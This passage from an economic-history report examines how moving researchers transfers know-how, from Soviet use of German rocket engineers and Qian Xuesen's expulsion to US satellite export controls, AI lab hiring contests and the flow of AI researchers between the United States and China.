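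The Soviet government then went back on its offer. On the night of 21 to 22 October 1946 it deported some 2,300 German experts, about 150 of them rocket specialists, along with their families. Some of the rocket specialists helped launch the first V-2s from Soviet soil in the autumn of 1947. When one of these rockets came down about 180 kilometres from its target, officials consulted two of the Germans, Kurt Magnus and Johannes Hoch, who helped find the fault in the guidance system. Soviet engineers had the drawings and hardware, but they still needed people who knew how the system behaved.

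After that the Germans lost their central role. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer of Soviet long-range missiles, saw them as potential competitors, according to Chertok. In 1947 Gröttrup's team proposed the G-1 while Korolev was developing the R-2. Both missiles were designed for about twice the V-2's range, and the ministry responsible could not afford to build both. By mid-1948 it had moved nearly all the rocket specialists to Gorodomlya, an island about 200 miles northwest of Moscow. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the island branch was meant to employ the Germans while isolating them from the main rocket work. In December 1948 Gröttrup told visiting officials that continuing with the G-1 made no sense unless his team could do experiments. The Soviet Union never built the G-1 or any of the team's later missiles.

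The German specialists were paid well, with Gröttrup earning 4,500 roubles a month when Korolev's deputy earned 2,500. But isolation made their knowledge go out of date, and they learned that useful work could prolong their captivity. Mick describes how Gröttrup and most of his colleagues refused to work on a new anti-aircraft missile. The few who agreed went to another laboratory and got home several years after the others. From about 1949, many of the leading Germans did what officials required but stopped offering new ideas. Officials could do little about this because they could not tell whether a scientist was unable or just unwilling to be creative.

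Most of the rocket specialists went home between 1951 and November 1953. The authorities kept leading scientists in all fields for one to five years after their original projects had ended, because these scientists knew too much about recent Soviet work. Employers use paid notice periods for the same reason.

### How much did the Germans contribute?

After the Soviet successes of 1957, many people in the West credited the Germans. On hearing that the Soviet Union had an intercontinental missile, one NATO official reportedly exclaimed, "We captured the wrong Germans." Historians have disagreed about this ever since. Willy Ley, a colleague of von Braun's, wrote in 1968 that the Germans had built nothing for the Russians and introduced no innovations. Chertok likewise saw no German features in the R-7, the missile that launched the first satellite, Sputnik. But Olaf Przybilski, a historian in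 Dresden, pointed out in 1997 that the R-7's conical shape closely resembles one that Gröttrup's team had proposed.

A similar shape is weak evidence of German influence, because engineers with the same problem often find the same answer. In *Gorodomlya Island*, the team's aerodynamicist, Werner Albring, considered Sputnik's rocket a genuine Soviet development, though he had good reason to claim some credit for it. He thought that both sides exaggerated. Western newspapers did not believe the Russians were capable of building it, while the East German press denied that Germans had played any part.

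Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the V-2 from later designs. The Germans helped Soviet engineers master the V-2 much sooner than they could have alone, as the CIA concluded in a 1960 report, though it also thought the Soviets would eventually have managed without help. The designs the Germans produced on the island had little influence. In terms of the lead equation, Soviet managers used the Germans to learn from the old leader (λ) but hardly at all to speed up their own research (s), while the United States used its Germans for both.

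Even in the United States, the Germans were only part of the effort. American companies working for the Air Force built the country's first intercontinental missiles, Atlas and Titan. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California built Explorer 1 and the upper stages of the rocket that launched it.

The Soviet Union, which isolated its German engineers, won the early races. It tested an intercontinental missile over its full range in August 1957, about 15 months before the United States did, and launched Sputnik four months before Explorer 1. Some of the reasons had nothing to do with the Germans. Soviet designers built a very large rocket early because their nuclear warhead was heavy. American officials had given the first satellite attempt to a Navy project, and turned to von Braun's group only after Sputnik. The United States won the Moon race, but it also spent far more. All four launches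 of Korolev's N1 Moon rocket failed, while the Saturn V succeeded. We can't calculate from these results how many months von Braun's group gained the United States.

### The expulsion of Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen moved from China to the United States in 1935 and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 he went to Germany with an American military mission and questioned von Braun. The Independent reports that US authorities revoked his security clearance in June 1950 because they suspected him of communist sympathies, which he always denied.

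Qian then tried to leave for China. Day says in *A dragon in winter* that Qian had only wanted to visit his parents. According to the history textbook *The American Promise*, officials detained him for two weeks, and for the next five years they refused to let him leave, watched his family and barred his research. He could still teach at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and in 1954 he published *Engineering Cybernetics*, a textbook on automatic control, which is essential to guiding missiles.

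In 1955 the US and Chinese governments agreed on Qian's return, apparently in exchange for 11 American airmen captured in the Korean War. He sailed from Los Angeles on 17 September with his wife and two children, according to *Qian Xuesen* by Historical Record of Chinese Americans. The US government never proved that he was a communist or a spy. Dan Kimball, a former Navy Secretary, called the deportation "the stupidest thing this country ever did", according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

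Some American officials later exaggerated what Qian had taken with him. In 1998 a Defense Intelligence Agency briefing described his move as an unauthorised transfer of Titan missile technology. *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret* (Aftergood, 2008) shows that this cannot be true, because the government did not award the first Titan contract until October 1955, after Qian had left. When he left, his knowledge of secret American projects was at least five years old, but his judgement, grasp of theory and experience of organising research had lost much less of their value during his confinement.

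In 1956 Qian proposed a Chinese missile programme and became the first head of the institute that would run it. He had few trained people, and Day notes that he had to teach students the basics of aeronautical engineering before the work could start.

The Soviet Union provided much of what China lacked. Under an agreement of October 1957, it sent R-2 missiles, their technical documents and instructors. This was the missile Korolev had defended against Gröttrup's G-1. Soviet advisers left in August 1960 as relations broke down, but the Chinese engineers had learned enough to finish their own copy of the R-2, which they launched that November. Designing a new missile was harder. Their first attempt, the DF-2, crashed in March 1962, and they needed another 27 months to make it fly properly. The Soviet Union had also armed a future rival. The historian Zuoyue Wang (2010) writes that during the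 1960s China came to see the Soviet Union as a greater threat than the United States.

| Milestone | Soviet Union | China | China's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First launch of the R-2 or its copy | 1950 | 1960 | About 10 years |
| Missile test with a live nuclear warhead | 1956 | 1966 | Nearly 11 years |
| First satellite | 1957 | 1970 | Over 12 years |
| Full-range test of an intercontinental missile | 1957 | 1980 | Nearly 23 years |

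China built a missile force quickly for a poor country, but it did not narrow the Soviet Union's lead, with or without Soviet help. Its lag grew, probably in part because of the political turmoil of the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966.

Qian's expulsion therefore explains less of China's progress in missiles than his title of "father of Chinese rocketry" suggests. Ren Xinmin, Tu Shou'e, Huang Weilu and Liang Shoupan, whom China honours as the chief builders of its missiles, had also studied in the United States or Britain, and all had returned by 1949. With these engineers and the Soviet R-2, China would probably have had a working missile in the 1960s without Qian. He may have made more difference by persuading China's leaders to start early and by organising the work after the Soviet advisers left.

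The American policy still looks like a mistake. If officials had left Qian alone in 1950, he might have visited his parents and come back. Even if he had stayed in China, he would have arrived before it had a missile programme or Soviet missiles to copy. The five-year delay therefore did little to hold China back, and it ended any chance that Qian would return to work in the United States.

### Britain's sale of the Nene engine

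Selling a follower a machine can sometimes help it more than deporting engineers does. In 1946 the British government approved the sale of Rolls-Royce jet engines to the Soviet Union, including the Nene, then one of the most powerful in the world. Soviet engineers took the Nene apart and copied it without a licence, though they had to work out how to make the heat-resistant alloy in its turbine blades. The first MiG-15 fighter flew with a Nene in December 1947. By November 1950 MiG-15s with Soviet-made copies were fighting American aircraft over Korea.

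This worked because the Soviet Union already had experienced engine designers and aircraft factories but lacked a good engine. A jet engine of 1946 was also much simpler than the modern weapons that Gilli and Gilli consider too complex to imitate quickly. But the engine was only part of the MiG-15's advantage. The US Navy's Panther fighter used a licensed version of the Nene and was considerably slower, partly because it had straight wings while the MiG's were swept back.

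Deported Germans also did important work on jet engines. A group in Kuibyshev under Ferdinand Brandner developed a turboprop, a jet engine that drives a propeller, and a descendant of that engine still powers Russia's Tu-95 bombers. Mick reports that Brandner hoped to earn a quick return home by cooperating fully. So deportation alone does not explain why Gröttrup's team achieved so little. Soviet managers gave Brandner's group an engine they meant to build, while Gröttrup's team had to compete with Korolev.

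### Satellites built without American parts

The United States tightened its satellite export rules because of worries about engineers' advice to China. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed while carrying an American-built satellite, Intelsat 708. Two American companies, Loral and Hughes, allegedly helped China find the causes of this failure and an earlier one. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) explains that the export licence covered information about the satellite but not about the rocket, and that officials feared the advice would improve Chinese missiles. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which treat them as weapons. The change took effect in March 1999.

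From 2002 the French company Alcatel Space advertised satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning that they contained no American parts and could fly on cheap Chinese rockets. The first one launched on a Chinese rocket in April 2005. The Space Review reports that Alcatel's market share rose from around 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004. In Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008), the Canadian supplier Com Dev said that it had reduced its use of American parts because of licensing delays.

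Several sources report a steep fall in the American market share, though they measure different things. Via Satellite (2000) counts new contracts, Hoffner cites a 2007 government report on satellite manufacturing, and Breaking Defense gives a figure for all space commerce.

| Source | Earlier American share | Later American share |
|---|---|---|
| Via Satellite | 75 percent, 1995–99 | 38 percent, first seven months of 2000 |
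| Hoffner | 63 percent, 1996–98 | 41 percent, 2002–05 |
| Breaking Defense | About 70 percent | Under 30 percent by 2008 |

Estimates of the money lost vary even more. The Space Review put American satellite makers' losses since 1999 at between $2.5 billion and $6 billion, based partly on conversations with executives. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group that wanted looser rules, estimated losses of $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, according to SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012).

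None of these figures isolates the effect of the rules. In 2001 the State Department blamed part of the decline on stronger competition and on technical faults in American satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. Hoffner adds that the collapse of the dot-com boom drove several American satellite companies into bankruptcy at about the same time. The strongest evidence against the usual story is that the American share reached 69 percent in 2013, higher than before the change, while the strict rules were still in force. Two years earlier, the trade expert William Reinsch had called the lost market share permanent in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry*.

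The ITAR-free satellites did not last either. By 2013 their manufacturer, by then called Thales Alenia Space, had stopped offering them. A State Department investigation found that its most profitable ITAR-free model had contained American parts all along, because some suppliers had neglected to get export licences.

In November 2014 the United States moved commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's looser rules but kept the ban on sending them, or any American parts, to China. This was only a partial reversal, since most customers for ITAR-free satellites had wanted to use them in China or launch them on Chinese rockets. New Space Economy's *The ITAR Trap* describes a further loosening in 2024.

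The satellite rules suggest that controls encourage others to build their own when foreign companies can already make most of the product and have customers who want to avoid the restrictions. Alcatel, an existing competitor, met both conditions, and the controls gave it a new selling point. But they did not permanently push American companies out of the market. Hoffner points out that how much the controls slowed China still needs research.

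Restrictions on people can work differently from a refusal to sell parts, which keeps the parts at home. A country that drives out a researcher sends that person's know-how abroad, as the United States did with Qian. But a follower may find it easier to redesign a component than to replace a researcher's tacit knowledge, so keeping researchers in might slow it for longer than withholding parts. Market share is a poor measure of a technical lead here, because Alcatel could win more orders without narrowing the lead.

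A little evidence suggests that the satellite rules also affected people. In 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates said that ITAR-free products were drawing some of the best scientists and engineers overseas, along with customers. But in a government survey covering 2009 to 2012, only 23 respondents (1.9 percent) said that export rules had led them to move production or research abroad.

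## How much do AI companies gain by hiring from one another?

Governments often decided where rocket engineers worked, but AI researchers mostly choose for themselves, and many move from one Californian company to another. Nobody has measured how many months of progress such a move is worth. The closest measurements come from ordinary information technology (IT), where researchers have estimated how much firms learn from the people they hire.

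### Hiring from firms that invest in IT

Prasanna Tambe and Lorin Hitt studied whether firms become more productive when they recruit from companies that invest heavily in IT. They used employment histories that several hundred thousand American IT workers had posted on a jobs website. According to Brookings, these workers made up as much as a sixth of the country's IT workforce.

Tambe and Hitt (2010), in *Job Hopping, Knowledge Spillovers, and Regional Returns to Information Technology Investments*, start with a production function, an equation that relates what a firm produces to what it uses. They then add a term for the IT of the firms it hires from:

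log V = β₁ log K + β₂ log L + β₃ log I + β₄ log H

V is the firm's output minus its materials, K its capital, L its other workers and I its own IT. H is the pool of IT know-how at the companies its recruits came from. Because every term is a logarithm, β₄ is roughly the percentage by which V rises when H rises by 1 percent and nothing else changes. If recruits brought nothing useful from their old employers, β₄ would be zero.

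For each company that had supplied at least 5 percent of a firm's new IT staff, Tambe and Hitt found the share of the company's employees who worked in IT. They added these shares to get the firm's H. H therefore depends on which companies the recruits came from, not on the number of recruits.

Tambe and Hitt found that β₄ was clearly above zero. Firms gained 20 to 30 percent as much from IT investment by the companies they hired from as from their own. Because successful firms may attract people from other successful firms, they also compared each firm with itself in different years, which gave a figure of about 20 percent. The final version of their paper, *Job Hopping, Information Technology Spillovers, and Productivity Growth* (2014), adds that the effect appeared only when IT workers moved, not when people in other occupations did. If the effect came only from similar firms exchanging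 staff, it should have appeared for the other occupations too.

Firms that invested more in their own IT gained more from their recruits, as the idea of absorptive capacity predicts. But most of these firms were learning to use technology that others had developed. A company trying to build the world's best AI model may gain either more or less from a recruit than a bank or retailer does from a good programmer.

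### Hiring AI workers

Wang and colleagues applied the same method to AI. They searched 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 for terms such as "machine learning", found about 1.2 million AI workers, and traced their moves among about 16,000 American firms. Their version of H is the average share of AI workers at the companies a firm hired from, with more weight on companies that supplied more workers.

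The study reports productivity gains from hiring AI workers that are two to three times as large as those from hiring ordinary IT workers, but only after adjusting for how few AI workers there are. The unadjusted gain is smaller for AI, with an estimated coefficient (β₄) of 0.005, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for IT in earlier research. Doubling the AI pool went with only about 0.35 percent more sales. But AI workers made up about 0.2 percent of the workforce and IT workers about 2 percent, so the gain is larger for AI when each estimate is divided by that group's share of the workforce.

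That adjustment is rough, since H doesn't count recruits. When Wang and colleagues put both kinds of hiring into one equation, the estimate for AI fell to 0.002, while the estimate for other IT was 0.005. Part of the apparent gain from AI recruits probably came from other IT staff the same firms had hired.

The gains also depended on where the AI workers came from. Firms benefited when they hired from companies that were "flat", with few ranks of management, or that did a lot of prototyping and experimenting, but they gained little by hiring from other companies. Wang and colleagues think that people in such companies do a wider range of work and so learn more that is useful elsewhere. Recruits from these companies had held more varied roles and received larger raises when they moved.

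Their measure of flatness casts some doubt on this explanation. They divide a company's number of employees by its number of ranks, counting at most 12 ranks. A company with 60,000 employees and 12 ranks scores 5,000, while a start-up with 60 employees and four ranks scores 15. The equation does not control for the source company's size, so the result may partly mean that recruits from large companies bring more.

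Cause and effect are hard to separate here too, because firms choose whom to hire. Wang and colleagues therefore used differences in how strictly states enforce noncompetes, which affect who is free to move, and got results in the same direction. But noncompetes also affect how much firms invent, which weakens this check.

### Where AI workers go

If AI workers mostly join companies that are already ahead, hiring could widen leads instead of narrowing them. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traced moves among listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The 10 percent of companies that hired the most AI workers made 55.8 percent of all AI hires in 2010 and 73.0 percent in 2022. The equivalent share for other workers stayed near 83 percent, so AI hiring was moving toward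 the level of concentration already found in other hiring.

Past hiring also helped a company hire more. In the United States, a company with twice as many past AI hires as another went on to attract about 2.06 times as many new ones, compared with about 1.95 times for other workers. The difference is small, but the larger recruiter can keep increasing its share only if the figure is above two.

The companies at the centre kept changing, however. Li and colleagues ranked companies with a score that gives more weight to hires from companies that are also popular destinations. On average, 72.6 percent of the American companies in the top tenth for AI workers were still there a year later, compared with 90.5 percent for other workers. At those rates, 38 percent of the AI group and 74 percent of the other group would remain after three years, assuming no company that dropped out returned. Some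 of the turnover in the AI group is probably due to chance, because its ranking is based on fewer hires and so fluctuates more.

Companies that rose sharply in the AI ranking later gained about 10 percent in value relative to similar companies. Their earnings did not clearly rise, so investors may have been responding to the same good prospects that attracted the recruits.

We can learn little from either study about the companies now building the most advanced models. Wang and colleagues' data end in 2023 and Li and colleagues' in 2022, before most of the recent competition for researchers. Both studies also define AI work broadly. The ten most central American companies in 2022 included JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors, while OpenAI and Anthropic were missing because they were not publicly traded.

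### Moves between the leading laboratories

The evidence on the leading laboratories is mostly news reports about famous people. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered leading AI researchers between $200 million and $500 million each. That October it laid off more than 600 people from its AI division. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some of them for OpenAI.

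Google DeepMind lost two prominent researchers within a week in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models, went to OpenAI. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his team from the start-up Character.ai, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes, left for Anthropic.

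Researchers also leave to found companies, though some later return. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders had spent between two and four years at OpenAI. The founders of Thinking Machines Lab, another OpenAI spin-off, had averaged three to four years there. By the summer of 2026, four of Thinking Machines' co-founders had left within a year, and one of them, Lilian Weng, was reportedly returning to OpenAI.

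Shazeer, Jumper and Weng each chose OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies whose models usually top the rankings. According to Axios, researchers weigh money, computing power and a company's chances of leading the field, among other things. At these two companies, they could also hope to profit from a public share sale. These factors favour the leading companies. But newspapers mainly report on famous people who join famous companies, so these cases can't show which way most researchers move.

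The offers are so large partly because a company is buying more than one person's work. According to Axios, top researchers bring judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other good people. One departure can also lead to more, so an offer of $200 million may partly reflect the damage to a rival, and we can't treat it as the value of the know-how alone.

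### Two before-and-after comparisons

Comparing Meta and Google gives a rough test of what these moves achieved. In September 2026, about a year after Meta's hiring drive, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked Meta third among AI developers, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google seventh. The recruits may well have helped, but Meta also gave them vast computing resources, and the ranking does not separate the two effects.

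Google then recovered despite losing researchers. In October, four months after Shazeer and Jumper announced their departures, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google was closer to the best models than at any time since February. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed only one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model above Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

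Google's recovery suggests that a large laboratory can lose two star researchers without an immediate setback, but it does not show that they were unimportant. They may have done much of their work on the new models before leaving, and the lead equation implies that a change in pace takes many months to have its full effect. Jumper was also best known for work on proteins, not language models.

### Noncompetes, notice periods and lawsuits

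California does not enforce noncompetes, so a researcher there can usually join a rival soon after resigning. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where courts will uphold a reasonable noncompete or a long notice period. Between August 2025 and June 2026, a new model took first place on Epoch AI's capability index about every six weeks. At that rate, about four new models would take first place while a researcher served six months' notice.

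Without noncompetes, companies can still sue over trade secrets, but they need evidence that someone passed on a secret. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that employees who left for OpenAI had taken confidential information, including source code. After a judge dismissed that version of the complaint in February 2026, xAI focused on a presentation that one of its engineers, Xuechen Li, had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI wanted to learn how it had trained its Grok 4 model.

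Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for good in June. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Lin found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or knew that he might have done so. Employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and Lin did not want to make them liable whenever they do. OpenAI said that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. xAI has sued Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing.

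The ruling makes it difficult to stop know-how from spreading through job interviews, where a company may learn something even from people it doesn't hire. According to Axios, more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of candidates. If Apple can prove this, its case will be stronger than xAI's, because using the codenames would suggest that OpenAI was looking for particular secrets.

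### Why are the leading models so close?

The leading companies' models have become almost equally capable, and the movement of staff between the companies is one possible explanation. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. By late October 2026 Epoch AI had revised Fable 5.1's score to 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly level at the top in November.

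The record had already been changing hands. These are the models that set a new one on Epoch AI's index between August 2025 and June 2026:

| Released | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.1 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 |
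| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 |

The record rose by about 1.2 points a month over this period, so a two-point gap represents less than two months of progress. Such small gaps are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.5 Pro, about 159 to 165, includes the score of the model that replaced it.

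Companies whose models have similar overall scores can still be good at different things. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics tests, but on software engineering it scored 164, below Fable 5.1's 167. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) finds that Google's models lean towards reasoning, while OpenAI's are more balanced. If recruits carried everything from one company to another, we might expect these differences to shrink, though companies also choose different priorities.

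A near-tie between two companies is weak evidence that hiring spreads know-how between them. In the lead equation, two companies that do research at the same pace end up level however little they learn from each other. To show that learning keeps them close, we would need evidence that one company does better research on its own and still can't pull ahead.

Several other things could keep the companies at a similar level. They rely on the same cloud providers, buy one another's services, and build on the same publications. Google's researchers described the transformer in a 2017 paper, so rivals could use the design without hiring any of them. Rival teams may also make the same discoveries independently, as German and Soviet rocket designers perhaps did.

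The amount of computing power may matter most. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They split each model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning into four parts:

- the computing power used to train the model;
- progress in techniques that the whole field shared;
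- the developer's own lasting advantage, or "secret sauce";
- anything peculiar to that model.

A recruit could take some of a company's secret methods to a rival, but not its computing power. Computing power explained 77 percent of the performance of the best model in the first year of the data, and 88 percent for GPT-4.5, the best model at the end of the data. Companies with similar amounts of computing power could therefore produce similar models even if nobody changed jobs.

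Hiring could matter more than this finding first suggests. Shared techniques let developers reach the same score with about a seventh of the computing power, and some of those techniques may have spread because people changed jobs. The method is designed to detect lasting advantages, so it would miss a technique that put one company ahead for only six months. The data also end before the hiring contests of 2025 and 2026.

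Mertens and colleagues found that know-how mattered more below the frontier. Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient with computing power as others. A follower that can't afford to match the leader's computing power may therefore gain more from a good recruit than the leader would.

### From universities to industry

Researchers who leave universities for companies may change what everyone else can learn. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) matched publications to American employment records and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The share who worked in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. Moves out of universities accelerated after the transformer paper of 2017, mostly because young researchers joined large, long-established companies.

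Pay is one likely reason. The best-paid 1 percent of AI researchers in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, after adjusting for inflation. At universities the equivalent figure rose only from $301,000 to $392,000.

After a permanent move to industry, researchers published 65 percent fewer papers a year and obtained 530 percent more patents. The percentage increase in patents is so large because few of them had patented before. Their chance of obtaining a patent in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points, while their chance of publishing a paper fell by 30 points. Researchers who had already lost interest in publishing may have been more likely to move, so the move may not have caused the whole drop in papers.

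Fewer papers would slow followers down and make them more dependent on hiring. In the baseline example, movers contribute 0.02 to the follower's learning rate and all other channels contribute 0.03. If a decline in publishing cut the contribution from other channels to 0.02, the lead would grow from 6 months to 7.5. Stopping all movement would then lengthen it to 15 months, compared with 10 if publishing had not declined.

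## How do AI researchers move between the United States and China, and what restricts them?

Many of the researchers whom American AI companies hire from one another originally came from China. The newest count is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. They traced more than 10,000 researchers from first degree to current employer, out of the 25,677 who had papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. The researchers entered their own career histories on the website that handles NeurIPS submissions, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026). A researcher's "origin" in this study is the country of their first degree, whatever their citizenship.

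### Where leading researchers train and work

More of these researchers now work in China than in the United States, the reverse of three years earlier. The 2019 figures in the table come from a smaller sample of 675 researchers, described in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025).

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
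| First degree from China | 29 percent | 46 percent | 57 percent |
| Working in the United States | 59 percent | 46 percent | 34 percent |
| Working in China | 11 percent | 27 percent | 41 percent |
| Working in China, among those with a first degree from China | 37 percent | 57 percent | 69 percent |

Differences of a few points in the table mean little. The 2019 figure in the last row includes people who were still studying, and Sheehan and Zhuang put the 2022 shares at 42 percent for the United States and 28 percent for China. But the trend is much larger than a few points, and The Economist found a similar one in a separate count. Half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

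One reason is that China trains far more people in science and engineering. It awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in those fields in 2020, while the United States awarded about 500,000, according to Ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site summarising a Washington Post article by Ma.

Many AI researchers stop publishing after moving to industry, so the count of researchers with NeurIPS papers probably misses many of the people who build the best American models. It may therefore exaggerate the American decline. Google ranked first among the counted researchers' workplaces in 2022, and Peking University did in 2025. Google may have lost researchers, or its researchers may just have published less.

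The United States still attracts far more researchers than it loses. The Carnegie Endowment reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures seem to reflect moves over whole careers rather than in a single year, because they roughly match the number of people in the sample who work in each country minus the number who took their first degree there.

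### What the 30-to-1 ratio counts

In 2025, 30 Chinese-origin AI researchers worked in the United States for every US-origin AI researcher in China, according to The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The ratio comes from the Carnegie study, so it compares NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree who work in the United States to those with an American first degree who work in China. In the same study, the 2022 ratio was 46 to 1.

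The ratio leaves out returning researchers, so it does not compare departures with returns. Yang Zhilin took a first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, then went back to China and founded Moonshot in 2023. In this study, Yang would count as a Chinese-origin researcher in China, just like someone who had never left. A Chinese citizen who took a first degree in Boston and then went home would count as an American who had moved to China.

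The sample also includes very few US-origin researchers in China. About 5,900 people in the sample had a Chinese first degree, and 31 percent of them, or roughly 1,800, worked outside China. Even if all 1,800 were in the United States, a ratio of 30 to 1 would mean only about 60 US-origin researchers in China. A few dozen more or fewer would change the ratio a great deal, so the fall from 46 to 30 is weak evidence of a trend.

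The ratio shows that China attracts few researchers who began their training in the United States, despite offering foreign scientists a new visa and generous grants. But a follower learns from people who have worked for the leader, whatever country they come from, so to judge how much know-how reaches China, we need to know how many Chinese researchers return from the United States.

### Who stays and who goes back

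Most Chinese-origin AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 have stayed in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up 100 of them and found that six years later, 87 were still in the country, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. Given the sample size, the true share who stayed could plausibly be between 79 and 92 percent. Historically, a similar share of Chinese students with American doctorates, about 90 percent, have stayed long term.

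Some of the ten who went to China were very influential. Two founded start-ups, two took leading roles in AI at large technology companies, and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders was Yang, whose company, Moonshot, now makes models that are among the best open ones in the world. The number of people who moved is therefore a poor measure of how much know-how went with them.

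Chinese companies are trying to bring more researchers back. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that ByteDance, Ant Group, Kuaishou and others had recruiting booths at NeurIPS. One doctoral student in Texas told KrASIA that about 30 percent of the AI researchers the student knew went back to China. That is one person's impression, but students may well be more willing to leave than the established researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed. Yao Shunyu's move to Tencent was a more direct transfer from OpenAI, one of the leading American laboratories.

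The bigger change is that fewer Chinese researchers go to the United States in the first place. In 2019, 56 percent of NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree were at American institutions. By 2025, 69 percent worked in China, so at most 31 percent could have been at American institutions.

This change affects the American lead in two opposite ways. If fewer Chinese researchers work in the United States, fewer can take American know-how home, so λm falls. But the researchers who stay in China also speed up its research instead of America's. In the baseline example, cutting λm from 0.02 to 0.015 lengthens the lead from 6 months to 6.7. If the leader's pace also drops from 1 to 0.98 and the follower's rises from 0.7 to 0.72, the lead settles at 5.8 months. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates that a small shift in where people do research can outweigh a proportionally larger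 drop in what returning researchers pass on.

American companies could lose many researchers who come from China or studied there. The share of US-based NeurIPS authors who earned their first degree in China rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Ifeng reports that 15 percent of contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, and that a leaked list showed half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China.

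Kaiming He's career shows how hard it can be to say which country gained from a researcher. He studied at Tsinghua, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. There he and his colleagues developed ResNet, a design for very deep neural networks. Nature found that their paper on it was the most cited of this century. He is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and also works for Google DeepMind. American companies could learn about ResNet by reading the paper, but they had to hire him to benefit from his judgement.

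### How far DeepSeek relies on people trained in China

More than half of DeepSeek's researchers seem to have spent their whole careers in China. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution studied the 356 researchers named on the company's seven main papers, the latest of which covers its V4 model of April 2026. They found career histories for 271 of them, and 145 of those, or 53.5 percent, had only been at Chinese institutions.

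Only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers had verifiably spent their whole careers in China, so experience abroad may be more common in DeepSeek's core team than among its other researchers. However, Johnston and Zegart may not have found career histories for all of the remaining 21.

Eighty of the authors had been at an American institution at some point, and most of them now work in China. They are also the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China, and those who stayed longer in the United States were no less likely to return.

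That return rate seems to contradict Sheehan and Zhuang, who found that only one in ten had gone to China. The rates differ because the studies started with different groups. Johnston and Zegart began with people who had written papers for a Chinese company, most of whom would naturally live in China. Sheehan and Zhuang began with people working in the United States, so only their study can show how likely a Chinese researcher there is to leave.

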